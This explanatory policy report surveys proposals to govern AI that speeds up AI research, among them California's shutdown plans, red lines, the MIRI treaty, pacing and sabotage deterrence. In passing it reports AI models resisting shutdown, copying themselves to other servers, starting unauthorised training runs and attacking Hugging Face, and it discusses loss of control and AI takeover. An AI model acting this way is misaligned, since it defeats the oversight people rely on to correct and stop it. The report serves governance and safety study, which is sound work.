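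A shutdown could include halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access, with help from cloud providers. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the newspaper Al Bayan, adds that independent experts would regularly check that models could not resist a shutdown or copy themselves to other servers. Both checks are already done as laboratory experiments, and they would become routine legal tests. The state also acknowledges in its report that a model already running on outside servers is difficult to disable. For instance, a shutdown order would do little about a model with published weights.

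Licensed auditors would monitor developers continuously and give regulators their findings without redactions, which would avoid part of the problem with METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's Rif Saurous told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report therefore suggests that officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies choose them. It also recommends shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and making developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

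None of this is binding yet. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 26 November) reported that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it before he leaves office. Lawmakers can propose new bills from 7 December. SB 813, passed in September, already creates a framework for independent verification organisations.

### What counts as self-improvement

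In June 2026 OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reported early signs of recursive self-improvement in existing systems. The plan uses the term to mean AI speeding up AI development, a broader meaning than the term has in descriptions of the other proposals.

| Source | What the term covers | Does it cover AI doubling the pace while people direct the research? |
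|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | AI accelerates AI development | Yes |
| Politico's description of the revised FRONTIER Act | AI systems help build new models with little human involvement | Probably not |
| Newsom's announcement | A model can design its own successor without human input | No |

The last two are summaries, and the legal texts may differ. But the wording matters, because METR found that AI at Anthropic mostly helps with research that people still direct. A law limited to models that design their successors on their own would not yet apply to the fastest documented acceleration of AI research.

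Requiring companies by law to track and publish indicators of self-improvement would avoid the need to decide when it has begun. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not yet exist, even though OpenAI's plan depends on them for its evaluations, audits and comparable transparency reports. If each company could choose its own indicator, as OpenAI and Anthropic do now, regulators could not compare the results.

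### A developer whose pace has doubled

Suppose a large developer finds that AI has doubled the pace at which its models improve. Nobody has been hurt, no model has deceived anyone or escaped, and people still direct the research.

| Measure | Must the developer report? | Must it act? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code (in force for signatories) | Probably, by updating its framework; no incident report | Reassess its risks if they have changed materially; add safeguards if they are unacceptable |
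| SB 53 (in force) | No incident report; a confidential summary of any assessment of internal risk | Only as its own framework requires |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No incident report | Not because of the doubling alone |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | The doubling is not itself a loss of control | The same |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (bill) | No incident report | Not because of the doubling alone |
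| FRONTIER Act, revised outline | Possibly, under the rules on self-improvement | Possibly undergo an audit |
| California's November proposals | Yes, the computing power it uses for automated research | Undergo independent testing; accept limits if the state imposes them |

The EU Code comes closest of the existing rules to requiring a report, because it asks developers to estimate when they will reach their next risk tier. A developer that expected to get there in 18 months would take about nine if its models started improving twice as fast. The Code requires signatories to keep their frameworks up to date, so the developer should revise the estimate and send the AI Office the new version. It must also reassess the framework if its models' risks are likely to change materially, or if it changes how it develops models in a way that could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable. A developer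 that judged its safeguards good enough might conclude that neither condition applied.

SB 53 is more explicit about internal use, where automated research happens. But faster research counts as a catastrophic risk only if the developer can connect it to a specific kind of disaster. Even then, the law requires the developer to assess and manage the risk but doesn't limit the pace of research. Gradual loss of control could fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, since it might never produce a "single incident" with 50 victims.

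### Why the laws wait for an incident

Tying duties to harm gives companies legal certainty. A court can count deaths and estimate property damage, but it would struggle to decide whether a developer's pace had doubled. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely with the method, so a company could break a law based on pace without knowing it, or avoid its duties by picking a convenient method.

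It also avoids penalising a capability that has not harmed anyone. An AI system that doubles a company's pace may also find flaws in the company's safeguards or make its models cheaper to run. If a high measurement brought penalties, companies would have a reason to stop measuring. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned in March that a restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk" may invite legal challenges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

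However, an incident may come too late to be a useful warning. Suppose a developer's pace doubles at the start of January, and one of its models first injures somebody at the start of December. The developer reports the injury within the required 15 days. By then, it has made as much progress as would have taken almost two years at the old pace, and its newest models may be far more capable than the one that caused the injury. If the first serious incident is an irreversible loss of control, the report will be useless.

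The arguments for waiting apply much more strongly to penalties and shutdowns than to a duty to report. A developer can report that its pace has risen by between 1.5 and 2.8 times without anyone deciding whether it crossed a threshold. SB 53 already gives companies a confidential way to report internal risks before any harm occurs, so trade secrets need not prevent reporting. The agency receiving the figures would still need the authority to ask for more and staff who could interpret them. Lawmakers could start with simple figures that companies already have, such as the computing power used for automated research, and require estimates of pace once evaluators agree on how to make them.

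## Proposals for red lines and an international halt

Laws and company thresholds mostly allow developers to keep working on dangerous capabilities under certain conditions. Some researchers want governments to forbid such capabilities, halt the training that produces them, or at least be able to slow that training. Their proposals variously restrict what an AI system can do, how far a company relies on AI, or the computing power and research that go into new models.

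### The Beijing red line

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines. The first is that AI systems should not "be able to" replicate or improve themselves unless they have "explicit human approval and assistance". It applies to exact copies and to new systems that are about as capable as the original or more so. The other four lines concern power-seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception.

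The words "be able to" make this red line a limit on capability. The Fudan researchers, who claimed that two models had crossed the line on replication, had ordered the models to copy themselves. Their experiment would not have crossed a line that covered only unapproved copying. It does count as crossing a limit on capability, because the models needed no human help once they had the order.

The scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to let a country's developers into global markets only if its rules passed an international audit. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines, for example through rigorous testing or mathematical proof. The red line on self-improvement depends heavily on the terms "approval" and "assistance", which the statement does not define.

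### Why ordinary coding assistance is caught

A simpler rule, that no AI may improve AI, would forbid everyday work. Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks a coding assistant to fix a slow function in the company's training software. The fix makes training 5% faster, and the company uses the time saved to train a slightly better model, which becomes the next version of the assistant. The assistant has helped to improve its own successor, though it only fixed one function.

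The Beijing wording permits this, because the engineer asked for the fix and checked it. The wording is less clear if she tells an agent in the evening to find and install 200 such fixes and glances at a summary the next morning, because she has approved the job but hardly assisted with it. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful human approval are still unclear.

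They avoid the problem by measuring how much a company depends on AI instead of judging each contribution. The draft treaty discussed below limits research that significantly advances general-purpose AI, whether a person or a machine does it. Under that rule, the 5% fix might be too small to be restricted, but a discovery that cut training costs to a tenth would be forbidden even if a person made it without a computer.

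### Measures tied to the level of automation

Clymer and colleagues based their proposal on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. The proposal sets two thresholds, each with two measures that developers should have in place by the time they reach it.

| Threshold | Measures |
|---|---|
| AI agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering | Staff thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its systems and establishes that they are safe; tools detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs |
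| AI agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities | The company rapidly tells its government about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models it uses only internally; security is strong enough to stop AI systems, insiders and well-resourced attackers from stealing critical software |

A company reaches the first threshold when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. If output is proportional to both staff numbers and productivity, laying off half the staff halves output. Giving up AI would reduce output by more than half if AI has more than doubled everyone's productivity. Anthropic has probably crossed this threshold, even if its employees greatly exaggerated their twelvefold gain.

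The second threshold is much higher. Agents would have to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with help from at most a handful of people with only generic technical skills. They would also have to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers spend on training. "Catastrophic" here means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never cross this threshold, since rapid improvement through software alone may be impossible.

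Both thresholds are proposed as a way for researchers and policymakers to communicate, and neither is binding. The measures do not halt research either, so this is the mildest of the proposals. It is also the most specific about preparation, because most of the safety practices would take over two years to put in place. Anthropic seems to have reached the first threshold sooner than that.

### Limits on computing power and research

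The strictest proposal comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty could last for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems and other conditions are met.

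| Amount of computing or hardware | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approved methods, after US and Chinese inspectors at the site give written consent |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Allowed without oversight |
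| Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

The ban would start at a hundredth of the computing power that brings a developer under California's SB 53. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that threshold by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars.

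Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a trained model can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training. Testing the finished model might reveal a danger only after it exists. Inspectors can measure computing power in advance, so it serves as a substitute for capability, though an imperfect one, because the same 10^24 operations could produce a harmless weather model or a model skilled at hacking.

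A limit on computing power also weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored, would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, then after four years a model that had needed 10^24 operations would need about 1/81 as many, and the same chips could train it in nine days. A single discovery can have a similar effect. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

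The draft therefore also restricts research. Governments would ban or monitor work on much better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across small sites to avoid detection, and on more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, check where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, though far more people know the basics.

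The draft was designed for a time when models could not do much AI research themselves. It warned that if somebody trained an AI able to automate a substantial part of AI development, governments would also have to control how people use it, which is harder to verify than whether anyone is training a new model. In August 2025, the draft said that existing models did not obviously have this ability. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has changed, so a treaty signed today would probably need to monitor existing models from the start.

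In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed building the restriction into the hardware. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and, for about ten years, make only "inference-only" chips, which run existing models (Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of the researchers). An AI system doing research on such chips could still write code and suggest new methods, but it could not test them there by training a large model. Existing training chips would remain a problem until owners retired them or inspectors monitored them.

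### Preparing to slow down

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon had more than 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

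*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces a letter that calls for preparing to slow AI development but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories think companies and countries are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to do it together. The post also includes statements from people who signed for quite different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks that survival depends on a coordinated slowdown. His colleague Dean Ball does not know whether one will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and their companies endorsed the letter.

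Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter understates the danger, and that security measures and oversight would be useless against a superintelligence that was improving itself. thezvi acknowledged that the wording is deliberately ambiguous but thought this was the right way to get so many signatures. The letter is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies are worried about automated research, but weak evidence that they agree on what to do about it.

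Four months later, "pacing" still had no settled meaning. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that nobody knows what it means or how to carry it out, which makes it easy to support in general and hard to defend in detail. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed in a jurisdiction. Although this definition is based on capability, the same group's most concrete plan limits an input to AI development.

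In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then shift computing power from improving capabilities to serving customers and doing safety research. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power going to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expect this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the year to agree on something more durable.

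An auditor would have to decide what counts as capabilities research. A company could train a model on harder programming problems and call it safety work because the model will later look for bugs in safeguards. The cap would also be less effective if researchers learned to get more from smaller experiments.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how states might stop one another without a treaty. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead through AI that improved itself without people, its rivals would fear that it might succeed and leave them at its mercy, or that it might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. This would give them a strong incentive to sabotage the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. The paper calls this deterrent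 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

The paper treats automated AI research as a reason for an attack before any system has caused harm. It distinguishes fully autonomous research from the AI-assisted research that companies do now, so coding assistance would not trigger one. But rivals would have to tell the two apart from outside. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could not say precisely how much AI was speeding up the work. A rival government with less information might attack a harmless project, or notice a dangerous one only after it had succeeded.

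Spies might see more than official inspectors do. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says it is entirely possible that China is stealing model weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to them than the US government has. If so, better security would make sabotage harder but also leave rivals less sure of what a company was doing. The MIRI draft tries to reduce this uncertainty through inspections, but it too relies partly on force, since it would concentrate chips in known places where other countries could disable them more easily if a government broke the agreement.

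### Visibility, timing and cost

| Proposal | Can outsiders see a violation? | Does the line come early enough? | What useful work would it forbid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | Rarely, without access to the model | Only if developers test a model before they use it | Research agents that need no help; perhaps cloud software that can start copies of a model by itself |
| Bare minimum measures | Rarely, without access to the company | The first threshold has probably been crossed; the second may leave time to prepare | None, though the safeguards would slow some work |
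| MIRI agreement | Often for large data centres; less often for small clusters and research | Yes for new models, but not for existing ones that can already do AI research | Most new general-purpose models, better training methods and better AI chips |
| Pacing the Frontier | Not until the tools exist | Preparation could start now, but the letter sets no trigger | None yet |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Large data centres are visible; how autonomously the AI works is not | Only if rivals detect the attempt in time | Fully autonomous AI research, and anything a rival mistakes for it |

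Red lines that outsiders can check tend to forbid more harmless work. Satellite photographs can reveal a data centre but not whether the engineers inside review their agents' code. Only the MIRI draft relies mainly on things that inspectors can count, and it would also stop companies from training a better general-purpose model for doctors or teachers. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that their plan would give up beneficial AI. They still support it because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or expects ordinary safeguards to work, could reasonably reject the plan.

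Critics also worry that a government able to track chips and interview researchers could abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, since it may leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers and international checks on how governments use them. The reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty.

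### Whether a halt could be verified in time

Verification gets harder as the forbidden activity gets smaller. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could easily find data centres with 100,000 H100 chips and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Governments would have to use sales records, whistleblowers and police investigations to find those they miss. New chips are easier to track because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The objection that a treaty can't be verified is therefore fairly weak for large training runs, but much stronger for research, which may leave little trace outside a few people's notes.

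Other critics say a halt would be premature because nobody has shown that the next models will be dangerous. Scher and colleagues answer that this uncertainty is a reason to stop early, since no one can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Waiting also lets chips spread and gives governments time to build secret facilities. The objection has less force against the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, because building the tools would not commit anyone to using them.

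### Whether defectors would gain

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might be safer if they slowed down, but any company that did so alone would risk falling behind. Countries face a similar problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They propose an international agreement that would give members access to chips, deny chips to non-members, and impose sanctions or stronger measures on any country that tried to build superintelligence anyway.

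ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes part of this reasoning. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. If US developers worked at half speed for a year while Chinese developers kept their old pace, the US would lose six months' progress, nearly its whole lead. But with fewer new American models to learn from, Chinese developers would probably slow down too. The article concludes that limits on American companies' inputs would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Lifland and colleagues likewise suggest starting with rules inside the United States and extending them abroad later. Both arguments concern a temporary slowdown. Over a halt of many years, Chinese companies would have time to develop their own methods.

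China shows some sign of interest. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI has written that AI shows a self-accelerating trend that includes recursive self-improvement. But Nautilus reports that neither the US nor the Chinese government has so far been willing to slow AI through regulation. President Trump opposes pacing AI development, and 80,000 Hours calculates that Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto.
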